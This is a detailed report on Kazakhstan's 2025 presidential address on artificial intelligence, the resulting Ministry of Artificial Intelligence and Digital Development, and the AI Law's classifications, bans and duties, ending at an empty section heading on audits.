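# Tokayev's September 2025 address and Kazakhstan's Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development

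## The September 2025 address and what it ordered

Kazakhstan is a Central Asian country of about 20 million people whose economy depends largely on oil and metals. In 2025 it set out to reorganise its administration around artificial intelligence (AI). In his annual Address to the Nation on 8 September 2025, *Kazakhstan in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev gave the country three years to become "a fully digital nation" and called for a Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development. The decree creating the ministry took effect ten days later, according to Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan Creates Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development* (2025). On 17 November Tokayev signed a Law on Artificial Intelligence, which took effect on 18 January 2026.

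Tokayev is a career diplomat and former prime minister and foreign minister who led the Senate, parliament's upper chamber, for ten years. He became president in 2019, when Nursultan Nazarbayev resigned after almost three decades in power. In 2025 the president was the strongest figure in the political system. He chose the prime minister with the consent of the Mazhilis, the lower chamber, issued decrees that bound the government, and signed laws or sent them back. Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov's government carried out policy. Bills started in the Mazhilis, and the Senate either passed them on to the president or returned them, as the news site Tengrinews explains in *Kazakhstan's Parliament passes Artificial Intelligence law*. In the same address, Tokayev proposed a single chamber, with a referendum in 2027 after at least a year of debate. A single chamber, the Kurultai, replaced both in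 2026, sooner than he had proposed.

### How an address takes effect

An address has no legal force of its own. The government turns its instructions into a plan of measures, which the president approves by decree. The government followed the same process after the September 2024 address and drafted a plan of 76 measures, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Government approves draft National Action Plan for implementation of President's Address*.

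The cabinet approved a draft action plan on 15 September 2025, a week after the speech, as The Astana Times reported in *Kazakh Government Approves Action Plan to Implement President Tokayev's Address*. The draft had 87 measures in eight areas, and the vote was unanimous, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *The Government Approved the National Action Plan*. The draft then went to the Presidential Administration, the president's staff. On 13 October, Tokayev signed the final version, which had grown to 104 measures, as Decree No. 1042, the President of Kazakhstan's *О мерах по реализации Послания Главы государства народу Казахстана* (2025) ("On measures to implement the Address").

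Each measure in the decree has a responsible body, a deadline and a "form of completion". That form may be a decree, a law ready for signature, a set of proposals or "information", meaning a report to the Presidential Administration. The Administration also supervises the whole plan. A few deadlines had already passed when Tokayev signed the decree, including the September deadline for the ministry, which already existed.

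Twenty of the 104 measures mention AI by name. Three of these end in a significant document: the Digital Code, the decree on the ministry and the draft of a national strategy. The other seventeen end in reports or proposals to the Presidential Administration, so a ministry can record them as fulfilled without having produced a working system.

### AI policy before the address

Much of what Tokayev ordered in September was already under way. He had asked for an AI strategy at a government session on 7 February 2024, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Concept for Artificial Intelligence Development for 2024-2029 adopted by Government*, and the government adopted the concept that July. It covers data, infrastructure, people, research and regulation, according to Digital Watch's *Kazakhstan's Concept for the development of artificial intelligence for 2024–2029* (2024). Interfax's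 *Kazakh govt adopts AI Development Concept until 2029* (2024) reports that Bektenov set a target for the concept of a fivefold rise in the number of products using AI by 2029.

In December 2024 Tokayev told the government to set up an AI council (Tengrinews, 2024), which followed in May 2025. Caspian Post's *President Tokayev Launches AI Council to Drive Kazakhstan's Tech-Fueled Future* describes it as an advisory body established under a presidential decree to guide national AI strategy. The council first met on 1 October, after the address. AI-Sana, a programme that trains students in AI, also started in 2025, before the address.

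The closest forerunner of the address was a meeting on 11 August 2025, four weeks earlier. There Tokayev named nine areas for AI policy and ordered a comprehensive programme for AI and digital transformation. He also asked for more teacher training, an expansion of AI-Sana and better regulation, as The Astana Times reported in *President Tokayev Calls for Urgent Action*. Central Asia's largest supercomputer cluster had just begun operating, and he wanted it open to all on equal terms. He called progress on his earlier instructions "unsatisfactory", according to Tengrinews' *No time to relax*.

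Bektenov responded on 12 August by creating a Digital Headquarters, a small group that he chairs and that includes the digital minister and the president's adviser on digitalisation. He wanted the work on regulation, fragmented data, supercomputer access and cybersecurity finished by December, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Olzhas Bektenov Holds Meeting on Implementation of Presidential Instructions*.

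The AI bill was older still. On 11 December 2024 Tokayev called for a law setting out principles for the responsible use of AI. The bill reached the Mazhilis on 5 February 2025, and deputies accepted it for consideration, as Tengrinews reported in *Kazakhstan to ban creation of fully autonomous AI*. A public presentation followed on 3 March, according to the Institute of Parliamentarism's *Artificial Intelligence in Kazakhstan* (2025). On 14 May, four months before the address, the Mazhilis approved the bill in first reading, together with related amendments to other laws. The bill had 7 chapters and 28 articles at that stage, and deputies were still asking about data leaks, deepfakes and who owns works made with AI, according to Astana Hub's *Kazakhstan forms the rules of the game for artificial intelligence* (2025).

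Against this background, the clearest novelties of September were the three-year deadline and the ministry.

### The three-year goal and the main orders

Tokayev justified the goal by saying that some states were making "remarkable progress" in AI while others fell behind, and that a country that delayed risked "the most severe consequences". He also said that AI was already changing how people, especially the young, think and behave. He presented the process as having no alternative, and digitalisation as a means to raise living standards.

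Tokayev did not define "fully digital" or set an indicator for it. This is awkward because the usual indicators were already high. Three weeks later he told the AI council that more than 92% of government services were available online and that cashless payments had passed 85% in 2024, according to *President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev held the first meeting of the Council* (2025) from Akorda, the presidential office. Without a definition, nobody can say in September 2028 whether Kazakhstan has met the goal.

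Four orders applied to the whole government:

- **The Digital Code.** Parliament was to speed up this general code on digital matters, covering AI, the platform economy and big data. The decree made it due for signature in December 2025, and it has since become law.
- **The ministry.** It was to grow out of the existing digital ministry, under "a specialist with the rank of Deputy Prime Minister". Innovation policy was to move to the Ministry of Science and Higher Education.
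- **AI in every sector.** The government was to ensure "full-scale integration" of AI across the economy. Tokayev attached no number or date.
- **Digital Qazaqstan.** A single strategy was to gather all digital and AI projects. It resembles the programme he had ordered on 11 August. The decree set March 2026 for a draft, and Tokayev approved the strategy on 9 June 2026, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan is Forming the Technological Foundation of the Digital Economy*.

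### AI under the seven priorities

The rest of the economic programme falls under seven priorities, and AI appears in each, though sometimes only in passing. The speech set a date for only one of the AI instructions, which was to launch Smart Cargo, a single digital system for customs and logistics, by the end of October 2025. Tokayev set the other deadlines in a decree he signed five weeks later.

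| Priority | AI instruction | Lead bodies | What is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Investment and finance | "Intelligent system" against cybercrime | Government, National Bank, prosecutors, security and financial agencies | Proposals December 2025, report April 2026 |
| 2. Manufacturing | Digitising geological data with AI | Government | Reports from December 2025 to December 2028 |
| 3. Agriculture | Satellite monitoring of farmland and forests | Government, regional governors | Proposals November 2025, reports in 2026 and 2027 |
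| 4. Transport | Smart Cargo and an AI freight platform | Government | Report October 2025 |
| 5. Utilities and water | Single water-data platform | Government, president's property office, governors | Reports February and September 2026 |
| 6. Entrepreneurship | Regulatory Intelligence Centre | Agency for Strategic Planning and Reforms, government | Report December 2025 |
| 6. Entrepreneurship | AI-based revision of legislation | Same agency, government, business chamber | Reports March and June 2026 |
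| 7. Human capital | AI-Sana | Government, governors | Report every quarter to the end of 2027 |
| 7. Human capital | AI lessons in schools, training for teachers | Government, governors | Report September 2026 |
| 7. Human capital | Monitoring of health services | Government, governors, health insurance fund | Report December 2026 |

Tokayev's instructions were most concrete where record-keeping was known to be poor. Officials lacked accurate figures on how much water the country has, some canals lost 50–60% of what they carried, and Tokayev said plainly that intake points had no modern meters. He asked for a platform to combine data on surface water and groundwater and feed a National Water Balance for long-term planning. In farming, the state had taken back more than 13.5 million hectares of agricultural land since 2022, but governors had given only six million of them to new users. Satellites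 already helped to find idle land, and AI was to add analysis of soil quality, yields and crop distribution. A separate digital map would combine land registry, mining and infrastructure data. For both water and farming, the software depends on measurements that someone must first collect.

The order on legislation is more ambitious. Kazakhstan had 21 codes and more than 300 laws, overloaded with amendments that often contradicted one another. A Regulatory Intelligence Centre at the Agency for Strategic Planning and Reforms, which answers to the president, was to streamline them. Tokayev said AI would make the revision quick and effective but did not explain how. Software can plausibly find conflicting clauses, but choosing which one to keep is a political decision, and he did not say who would make it.

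The address's main education target was for the AI-Sana programme to involve up to 100,000 students in high-tech projects. Tokayev told the AI council that more than 440,000 students had received AI certificates through the programme by 1 October, but that figure counts students who completed some training rather than those who worked on projects. For younger pupils, he wanted a course on the basics of AI, teachers able to use the technology, and "Qazaq Digital Mektebi", a distance-learning model for small rural schools.

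Tokayev gave one instruction on AI in health care, which was that a new system should use it to monitor the quality and volume of care. He complained that the Social Health Insurance Fund had in effect become a budget regulator that held down spending by tightening control over clinics. AI was also to support a centre for demographic forecasting, the tax authority and a construction platform. Tokayev told artists only to "adapt to the demands of the times", and the decree turned this into a request for proposals on AI in culture by December 2025.

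### Risks, and the missing AI bill

Tokayev said very little in the speech about the dangers of AI. Near the start, in a survey of world disorder, he mentioned "extremely dangerous weapons powered by artificial intelligence". Later he called online fraud one of the most serious threats to financial security, but linked it to digitalisation in general. He did not raise deepfakes, personal data protection, wrong decisions by automated systems or job losses.

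Tokayev's address set out a programme for adopting AI, and he raised the risks at other meetings instead. At the August meeting he spoke of deepfakes, stolen biometric identities and more than 40 significant data leaks since the start of the year. At the AI council in October he warned that automation would put a significant part of the workforce out of work, and that students who rely on chatbots may lose the habit of critical thinking.

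Tokayev did not mention the AI bill in his address, although it had already passed its first reading and he urged parliament to pass a banking law, a Construction Code and amendments on electric scooters. The decree does not mention the bill either. He did list AI among the subjects that the Digital Code should cover, but where AI rules belonged was still in dispute. In *Предложения и рекомендации по проектам Законов Республики Казахстан «Об искусственном интеллекте»* ("Proposals and recommendations on the draft laws 'On Artificial Intelligence'"), a review of an early draft, the Institute of Parliamentarism had objected that AI is used in every field, so its rules belonged in one act common to all sectors or in the Digital Code itself. The Institute also found the relation between the bill and the code unclear.

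Parliament continued work on its AI bill after the address. In early October Akorda published a speech in which Tokayev noted that the Mazhilis had passed the bill in second reading a week before, and he called it timely. The AI Law therefore did not originate in the address. The bill as introduced, the Parliament of Kazakhstan's *Жасанды интеллект туралы* ("On Artificial Intelligence"), made an unnamed "authorised body" within the central government responsible for AI policy, and the new ministry ordered in the address was an obvious candidate for that role.

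### First reactions

The technology sector welcomed the speech. Evgeny Pitolin of the QazTech Alliance, an association of Kazakh and foreign technology firms, said the number of references to digitalisation and AI was "off the charts", as quoted in The Astana Times' *Experts Reflect on Tokayev's Digital Vision*. He was unsure whether the ministry would be a new body, which would enlarge the cabinet, or the existing one with more functions. The official text of the address shows that it was to be the latter.

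Bagdat Mussin, chairman of the telecoms company Kazakhtelecom, thought the plan to bring digital technology into every sector was realistic because the country had the staff and the supercomputer. He wrote that AI brings transparency and reduces corruption. He based his view on his own experience, and he was not a neutral observer, since he had once headed the digital ministry that Tokayev wanted to upgrade.

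Assel Abildayeva, dean of the business school at Maqsut Narikbayev University, argued that countries with credible standards for data, AI risk and citizens' rights can attract investment and talent, and that Kazakhstan should become a "rule-maker". To do so, she said, it would have to offer its partners "standards worth adopting".

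## The ministry: formation, powers and results

Tokayev signed Decree No. 997 on 18 September 2025. It turned the Ministry of Digital Development, Innovations and Aerospace Industry into the AI ministry he had called for ten days earlier, according to Tengrinews' *New ministry established in Kazakhstan* (2025). Innovation policy went to the Ministry of Science and Higher Education, as he had ordered. Each ministry became the old one's legal successor for the functions it received, as The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Restructures Digital Ministry* explains, and the government had to divide the staff between them.

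### What was new and what was renamed

Most of the new ministry, including its work on AI, was carried over from the old one. In May 2024 the government set up a committee for AI and innovation inside the old ministry to carry out AI policy and help prepare legislation, according to AKIpress' *Kazakhstan creates Artificial Intelligence and Innovation Development Committee* (2024).

The Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development lists five committees: aerospace, information security, telecommunications, public services, and digital assets and breakthrough technologies. None is named for AI, which the Digital Assets and Breakthrough Technologies Committee handles along with innovation, the electronics industry and digital assets such as cryptocurrencies. The ministry's English description of its responsibilities includes aerospace, mapping, communications, personal data, digital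 assets and several other fields, but not AI.

The government approved the ministry's statute on 9 October 2025 and amended it on 25 December. The amended statute's list of functions is numbered to at least 421 and includes licensing cryptocurrency mining and checking whether the national postal operator follows anti-money-laundering rules. The transfer of innovation policy was less complete than the decree suggests. The ministry still coordinates Astana Hub, the technology park for start-ups, and the December amendments required it to write rules for monitoring the "national innovation system".

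The clearest change was in the minister's rank. Zhaslan Madiyev, who had run the old ministry since 6 May 2024, became deputy prime minister as well as AI minister on 29 September 2025, according to his official biography, the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Deputy Prime minister*. He began his career as a bond trader at Morgan Stanley in London and managed the Kazakh arm of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance from 2022 to 2024. A first vice-minister, Rostislav Konyashkin, and four vice-ministers work under him. The ministry's schedule of public reception hours for Konyashkin and one of the vice-ministers begins in July 2025, so both were in place before the old ministry was converted.

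Madiyev was reappointed on 3 September 2026, after the Kurultai election. Radio Azattyq, the Kazakh service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, reported that day that 17 ministers had kept their posts in a cabinet of 21 departments.

### The Digital Headquarters and the AI council

Even after his promotion, Madiyev shares control of digital policy with other officials. The Digital Headquarters, which Bektenov created in August 2025 and chairs, makes decisions that bind government bodies, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan. Its members include Madiyev, the head of the Government Office and the chair of the Agency for Strategic Planning and Reforms.

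The Digital Headquarters acted before the new ministry existed. By 10 September 2025, the date of kt.kz's *Digital Headquarters has adopted a number of decisions* (2025), it had met to discuss the address and set deadlines for other departments. The health sector was to merge seven information systems into two by 20 December. According to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Digital Headquarters has adopted a number of decisions*, energy and heating companies were to use AI to find faults in their networks from 1 December, and the fuel and energy sector needed a working information security centre by 20 December.

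The AI council has no such authority and only advises, but Tokayev leads its meetings and can issue instructions based on its discussions. After the second meeting, in May 2026, he told the government to propose ways of measuring how AI and the digital economy affect gross domestic product (Interfax-Kazakhstan, 2026). The government therefore still lacked an agreed way to measure the three-year programme's economic effect eight months after it began.

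### Powers under the AI Law

Until January 2026 the ministry relied on its statute and older digital legislation. The AI Law, the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025), then added powers specific to AI. Under Article 12 the government develops the main lines of AI policy, chooses the operator of the national AI platform and approves a list of priority sectors for AI. The law gives most of the remaining powers to an unnamed authorised body, which in practice is the ministry.

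Article 13 grants the ministry, as the authorised body, "strategic, regulatory, implementation, control and supervisory functions". The ministry shapes policy within the directions that the president and government set, drafts and approves regulations, and proposes changes to legislation. It also decides which documents the owners of AI systems must keep. It approves the criteria for deciding whether software counts as an AI system, an important power because narrower criteria mean the law covers fewer products.

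### How the national AI platform works

The platform is a state-run environment for storing data and for building, training and testing AI models. Articles 13, 14 and 25 to 27 set out how it works:

1. State bodies organise their records into data libraries, collections structured so that a model can learn from them, and give the operator access to their data. They follow data-management requirements that the government approves.
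2. The operator, a legal entity, collects, processes and stores the libraries. It also maintains the platform and develops models and software for it.
3. Developers build, train and try out their products in a "controlled environment" for a limited period. The ministry sets the procedure for dealings between the operator and the people or companies that use the platform.
4. The operator grants computing time under rules that the ministry approves. The ministry also decides which categories of user come first, and access must take account of the list of priority sectors, which the ministry drafts.

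Private owners and holders can also create data libraries. They may control how others use the libraries for training, and may ask how the resulting models work, but only as far as needed to check that a developer has kept to the terms. They are responsible for the quality of the data and must state the conditions of access.

The ministry has a large say in who gets scarce computing power. The law does not list the priority users or set a minimum share for universities or small firms. In August 2025, Tokayev asked for developers to have access on equal terms, but whether they get it depends on the ministry's rules.

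Special state bodies, the legal term for the security, intelligence and state protection services, are exempt only from supplying data and forming libraries. Like other state bodies, they may develop and deploy models and software for the platform, so they can benefit from it without contributing data.

According to the transcript of the Senate debate of 23 October 2025, Senator Zakirzhan Kuziev asked how the ministry would keep the libraries accurate when state bodies publish conflicting statistics. Vice-Minister Dmitriy Mun replied by explaining how models learn from text and from numbers. Kuziev objected that he had not asked about that, and said the system would give wrong answers if the statistics were false. Mun then said that data reach the platform through Smart Data Ukimet, the government's data hub. Under the controls he described, the heads of state bodies are personally responsible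 for the quality of the data they send, officials sign monthly statements that the data are correct, and "data auditors" from the statistics bureau compare databases. These controls should catch clerical errors and contradictions. They are weaker against a department that has a reason to report good figures, because that department is the first to sign off on its own data.

### Promoter and supervisor in one ministry

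An obvious objection to this arrangement is that one ministry both promotes and polices AI. Under Article 3 of the AI Law, the aim of state regulation is to develop AI and stimulate its use, while safety and transparency are in the list of objectives below. The Digital Assets and Breakthrough Technologies Committee describes itself as responsible for the "development and regulation" of AI, and it also coordinates Astana Hub. An official who finds fault with a start-up's product may therefore work beside colleagues whose job is to help that start-up grow.

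The conflict is sharper for the state's own systems. Mun told the Senate that the ministry had created more than ten AI assistants with other state bodies and had simplified the procedures for building products on the platform, to make development faster and cheaper. The ministry also reviews such systems before they go into use. If an assistant gives citizens wrong advice about benefits, the authority that should investigate may have helped to build it. The ministry is also responsible for personal data protection, so a complaint about misuse of data could go to the same ministry.

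No senator raised this objection. The nearest thing to an official reply came when Senator Bekbol Orynbasarov asked who would bear the risk if an algorithm caused losses to the state budget. Mun answered that the ministry examines the technical specification, purpose and budget of every new state information system and makes sure that a person makes the final decision. He said that no state system decides anything without a human signature. Human sign-off is a safeguard, though an official who must approve hundreds of recommendations a day may stop reading them. Mun's answer does not address the objection, because the ministry itself carries out the review.

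The arrangement has a practical justification, because a separate regulator would have to hire from the same small pool of specialists. Senator Suindik Aldashev told the same session that Kazakhstan was acutely short of engineers, programmers and data analysts. A less demanding remedy would be to leave policy and promotion with the ministry and have an outside body review the systems it helps to build, though the AI Law does not require such a review.

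### From the address to the strategy

The ministry more or less met its first deadlines. The table compares the dates in the plan Tokayev approved in October 2025, and in his later decree on the strategy, with what happened.

| Step | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion of the ministry | September 2025 | Decree of 18 September 2025 |
| Digital Code ready for signature | December 2025 | Adopted by mid-2026 |
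| Draft of Digital Qazaqstan | March 2026 | Strategy approved on 9 June 2026 |
| Action plan for the strategy | 9 September 2026 | Approved in August 2026 |

According to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, Madiyev reported to the government in mid-2026 that the Digital Code had been adopted, along with laws on digital assets, cybersecurity, and telecommunications and data centres. A new constitution, adopted by referendum, includes a right to the protection of personal data.

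The President's Decree No. 1311, which approved the Digital Qazaqstan strategy, makes the heads of state bodies personally responsible for reaching its key indicators. This is stricter than the 2025 plan, under which a department could fulfil most of the AI measures by submitting a report. The action plan covers services for citizens, support for business and the economy, and public administration, according to Telecompaper's *Kazakhstan approves national digital action plan through 2029*. On 6 October 2026, Bektenov's government reviewed progress on the strategy, according to Nomad's *В Правительстве рассмотрели исполнение поручений Президента по реализации мероприятий стратегии Digital Qazaqstan* (2026) ("The government reviewed the execution of the president's instructions on the Digital Qazaqstan strategy").

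The strategy also moves the deadline for a fully digital state. The address set a three-year goal, which would end in September 2028. The strategy, approved in June 2026, again sets the goal for "the next three years", which moves the deadline to mid-2029, and the strategy itself runs to the end of that year. Madiyev called its approval the "starting point" of the transformation, although nine of the original 36 months had already passed.

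In exchange, the strategy has what the address lacked, which is numbers. gov.kz's *Kazakhstan has adopted the National Strategy "Digital Qazaqstan" until 2029* gives these targets:

- at least 20% of the population able to use generative AI
- "smart city" standards for at least 70% of city dwellers, and response times to incidents cut by a third
- at least double the exports of IT services, and three home-grown companies worth over $1 billion
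- computing centres with a capacity of 1 gigawatt

The ministry also expects AI and digitalisation in industry, mining, logistics and energy to add an average of 1.5 percentage points a year to GDP by the end of 2029. This forecast warrants caution because it came about a month after Tokayev asked the government how to measure such an effect. The targets are useful but still do not define "fully digital".

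### Computing capacity, Nvidia and electricity

The ministry's strongest results are in computing. According to Madiyev's mid-2026 report, the supercomputer clusters launched in 2025 entered the TOP500, the world ranking of the most powerful supercomputers, and start-ups, universities and state bodies use them. *Kazakhstan’s AI Strategy* (The Times of Central Asia, 2026) summarises his account of the strategy, which starts with energy and computing and builds up through chips and cloud services to language models.

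The largest project is Data Center Valley, a cluster of data centres at Ekibastuz. Construction began in 2026. The ministry described the planned capacity as "at least" 1 gigawatt mid-year and "up to" 1 gigawatt in October. According to gov.kz's *NVIDIA Founder and CEO Visits Astana for the First Time* (2026), customers have reserved all 215 megawatts of the first phase, which suggests demand but does not mean that the capacity is already operating.

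Nvidia, the American chip company, is so far a supplier and an event partner. Its H200 processors run the state's Alem.Cloud clusters, and it was general partner of a month of AI events in Astana. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, visited on 23 October 2026, toured the Alem.ai centre, met students and start-ups, and said that AI would raise Kazakhstan "to a new level". The ministry's long account of the day mentions no investment by Nvidia or new chip order.

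The "Digital Silk Road" is a joint venture for data centres, satellites and cables. Madiyev hopes it will be part of a business worth over $100 billion. The memorandum behind it, announced on 7 October 2026, is a framework document that leaves the projects and sums to separate agreements. The parties gave themselves 100 days to agree on a plan.

A shortage of electricity could hold all of this back. Aldashev told the Senate that Kazakhstan had been short of 2 billion kilowatt-hours in 2024 and expected a deficit of 5 billion in 2025. Running constantly at full load, the first phase of Data Center Valley would use about 1.9 billion kilowatt-hours a year, nearly as much as the 2024 shortfall. At 1 gigawatt, the centres would use almost 8.8 billion. Actual use would be somewhat lower, but of the same order of magnitude. The October 2025 plan included more coal power and planning for a second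 and third nuclear plant. Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, expects to begin active construction of a plant in Kazakhstan only in 2027, according to Interfax-Kazakhstan, so nuclear power is unlikely to help before the strategy ends. Unless other new plants open in time, the data centres will compete with households and factories for power.

### Training and rankings

In October 2026 the ministry counted 706,023 students with a certificate from the first stage of AI-Sana, up from about 440,000 a year earlier. In the second stage, 104,459 students took training and 67,264 earned certificates. The number trained in the second stage nominally exceeds the address's target of involving up to 100,000 students in high-tech projects. But the programme reports 442 AI solutions in testing or use, or one for every 236 second-stage students, so most of these students have probably taken a course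 without building anything.

Smaller programmes give a better idea of how many specialists the country is producing. Tomorrow School, a free programming school in Astana, admitted 493 students to its main course in its first two years, and 79 of them found IT jobs while still training. About 55,000 civil servants have completed a basic AI course. A programme for senior officials is meant to train 500 by the end of 2026, and its first group had 99.

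The ministry says Kazakhstan ranks first in its region for government readiness to use AI, and Kemelova (2026), in *Kazakhstan Advances in Global Digital Rankings as AI Infrastructure Expands*, reported further gains in November. In the Senate, the bill's rapporteur cited Stanford University's AI Index, which placed Kazakhstan among the top 15 countries for adapting legislation to AI. Countries score well in such rankings for laws, strategies and infrastructure, which a determined government can produce quickly. The rankings are a poor guide to whether people such as farmers and patients have noticed any difference.

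The ministry's count of billion-dollar companies should also be treated with caution. The ministry calls Higgsfield, which makes video-generation software, the country's first. In October 2026 it announced another "based in Kazakhstan", Network School, an education and technology community founded by the American investor Balaji Srinivasan. Network School was raising money at a valuation of $2 billion. It had agreed to move its headquarters to Astana only in July, so it hardly fits the strategy's target of home-grown firms.

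### Assistants, accuracy and missing data

Citizens are most likely to encounter the ministry's work in public services. By mid-2026, state bodies had used AI to process more than 2 million appeals sent through e-Otinish, the state's online system for complaints and requests. At a self-service centre in Astana, visitors can use ordinary language to request government services from an assistant called alem.gpt.

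Mun told senators in October 2025 that the assistants answered with 80–85% accuracy. He presented this as a stage in training and gave the goal as 90–95% or even 99%. For the assistant on public services, 150 employees of the state's service centres had asked it questions and corrected its answers. Madiyev's report in 2026 gave the number of appeals processed but no error rate. An error rate of 15–20% is tolerable for finding the right form, but much less so for telling someone whether they qualify for a benefit.

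Better AI models will not help sectors that lack digital data. Senator Ali Bektayev said that 81% of data were digital in education, 59% in finance and in social security, 33% in energy, 25% in sport and tourism, 13% in business and only 2% in science. He added that state bodies had no common format for exchanging data and kept much of it in closed departmental systems. The ministry expects part of its extra growth to come from energy, where two thirds of the data were not yet digital.

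The ministry has begun to tackle the closed systems. Since the start of 2026, state bodies have had to develop software on QazTech, a common government platform, and 108 information systems of central bodies are to move there by the end of 2027. This should make existing data easier to combine. Digitising paper records and collecting data that nobody has ever recorded will take longer.

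## The AI Law: classification, bans and duties

The AI Law sets duties for anyone who owns, holds or uses an AI system in Kazakhstan. Parliament finished the bill within eight weeks of the address, although deputies had been working on it since February.

### Passage through parliament

The Mazhilis passed the bill in second reading in late September 2025. By 7 October it was with the Senate, according to a note to clients from the law firm SOLIS Partners on how to prepare.

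Senators debated the AI bill on 23 October together with two companion bills, one amending various acts on AI and digitalisation and the other amending the Code of Administrative Offences. According to the Senate transcript, they approved most of the AI bill in first reading, rewrote some articles through six unopposed amendments, and returned it to the Mazhilis. The changes to the Code went through two readings that day. Parliament adopted the AI Law on 29 October and Tokayev signed it on 17 November. Official publication the next day started a 60-day wait, according to the law firm Vakhidov & Partners on Legal 500, and the law took effect on 18 January 2026.

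One Senate amendment changed Article 18, which sets out what owners and holders must do when they find a risk that a system will perform a banned function. The Mazhilis version required them to act immediately to minimise the damage, if necessary by shutting the system down. Senator Bibigul Akkuzhina, who presented the bill, said the Senate wanted them to prevent damage as well. The change matters most before anyone has been hurt, because an owner could otherwise have argued that there was no damage to minimise.

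### From "technology" to "functional ability"

An earlier draft defined AI as an "information and communication technology" that could imitate or exceed human cognitive functions. The Institute of Parliamentarism objected that AI covers many technologies, including machine learning, computer vision and language processing, and proposed calling it a set of technologies. The Mazhilis dropped the word "technology", and the AI Law defines AI as the "functional ability" to imitate human cognitive functions, with results comparable or superior to those of human intellectual work.

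Yekaterina Smyshlyaeva, a Mazhilis deputy, told the Senate that AI no longer fitted the idea of a technology or set of technologies and was an entirely new kind of entity, which could exist in biological media as well as in computers. The drafters had therefore kept AI itself outside legal relations and started regulation with the "AI system", an information technology object that runs on one or more AI models. This let them fit AI products into the existing rules for software and digital services.

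The definition of AI excludes very little on its own, since even a pocket calculator imitates a human skill and gets better results. The definition of a model is narrower, requiring a software product for "specialized tasks" that can adapt to changing conditions and learn from accumulated experience. A strict reading could exclude a model that its developer no longer updates after training. The ministry will have to settle such cases in its criteria for what counts as an AI system.

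According to notes in the official Russian text, a law of 24 June 2026 amends the AI Law's definition of an AI system, the ministry's power to set the criteria and the paragraph on risk levels. The changes take effect 60 days after publication. All three passages originally used the term "object of informatisation", so the amendments may have been meant to match the vocabulary of the Digital Code. The Code took effect in July 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation and the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence in Kazakhstan*.

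### Risk, autonomy and mode of use

Article 17, as signed in November 2025, classifies every AI system by risk, by autonomy and by mode of use.

The risk level depends on what would happen if the system failed or stopped. Users would hardly notice if a minimal-risk system failed. If a medium-risk system failed, it could make users' work less effective or cause moral harm or material damage. If a high-risk system failed, it could cause an emergency or "significant negative consequences" for defence, the economy, infrastructure, users or human life. Owners or holders classify their own systems, following general rules for information technology objects.

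These criteria are vague. The law does not define "significant", and a serious loss to customers could point to either medium or high risk because both definitions mention users. The focus on failure is a bigger problem. A recruitment system that works as designed and steadily rejects women has not failed in any obvious sense, so its harm may not affect its risk level. Owners also have a reason to choose the lower level because, according to the professional services firm EY, the fine for neglecting risk management applies only to high-risk systems.

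A system's level of autonomy depends on how much control a person has over its decisions. A low-autonomy system offers recommendations or forecasts, and a person always makes the decision. A medium-autonomy system makes decisions that a person can correct or cancel. In a high-autonomy system, human correction is completely excluded or technically impossible.

The earlier draft banned "fully autonomous" systems, but the final law permits high autonomy under conditions set by other laws. In the Senate, Sovetbek Medebayev asked who is responsible for autonomous machines, citing a Yandex robot that had blocked a government motorcade. Smyshlyaeva replied that such systems were not yet widespread and that some, such as driverless vehicles, would need their own law. Under the wording of Article 17, however, a driverless car that an operator can stop remotely might count as having only medium autonomy,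 and would then not need a separate law.

The mode of use can be open, closed or local. Anyone may use, modify and distribute the architecture and parameters of an open system under its user agreement. The owner or holder of a closed system restricts access to its architecture and parameters. A local system trains and runs on its holder's own infrastructure, with no connection to public networks. The categories overlap because a company can run an open model on an isolated server. Article 17 prescribes local systems for data that other laws restrict access to, but also lets open systems process such data if they meet the requirements of informatisation legislation.

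### The seven bans

The law bans creating or operating systems in Kazakhstan if they have any of seven functions. Two of the bans expressly allow exceptions under other laws.

| Banned function | May other laws make exceptions? |
|---|---|
| Manipulating people so that they cannot make informed decisions, or make harmful ones | No |
| Exploiting age, disability, social position or another vulnerability to cause harm | No |
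| Social scoring: rating people over time by their behaviour or personal characteristics | **Yes** |
| Collecting or processing personal data unlawfully | No, but data protection legislation determines what is lawful |
| Classifying people by biometric data in order to discriminate | No |
| Detecting a person's emotions without consent | **Yes** |
| Creating and distributing output that other laws prohibit | No, but those laws determine what is prohibited |

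Only a law can create an exception, so a ministry cannot do it by order. But the AI Law sets no conditions for such exceptions. Parliament could, for example, let the police read emotions in a crowd without requiring a judge's permission or limiting how long they keep the results.

The earlier draft also banned real-time remote biometric identification in public places, except where laws allowed it, and the building of recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting faces from the internet or security cameras. The final list includes neither ban. According to Vakhidov & Partners' summary on Legal 500, the companion law moved both subjects to the personal data law, which prohibits building databases by indiscriminately collecting personal data from public sources. It also allows biometric identification in public places without consent to protect the constitutional order, public order,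 rights, health or morals. The public order exception alone could cover most police uses of facial recognition.

### Duties of owners and rights of users

Seven principles underlie the detailed rules: legality, fairness and equality, transparency, accountability, human well-being and free will, data protection, and safety. Most are very general. Accountability is more demanding, because owners, holders and users must keep continuous control over a system, each according to their role. The Institute of Parliamentarism had pointed out that ordinary users can change only the settings a service offers them.

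Owners and holders must manage risk throughout a system's life, whatever its risk level. They must identify known and foreseeable risks, assess them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. They must also update the assessment at least once a year, which the earlier draft did not require. Other duties are to protect the system against intrusion and failure, help users with problems, and let them read the user agreement before they start using the system. The amount of documentation depends on how strongly the system affects people's safety, rights and interests, and public order.

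Users may ask for an explanation of results that affect their rights, and for information about the data behind a decision. They may also refuse to deal with an AI system unless a law obliges them to. The right to information about data extends only as far as the user agreement provides, and the owner normally writes that agreement, which weakens the right. It is also subject to rules on personal data and commercial secrets. EY also lists a right to demand that owners correct AI decisions, but Article 16, on users' rights, contains no such right.

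### Audits and the rules issued so far

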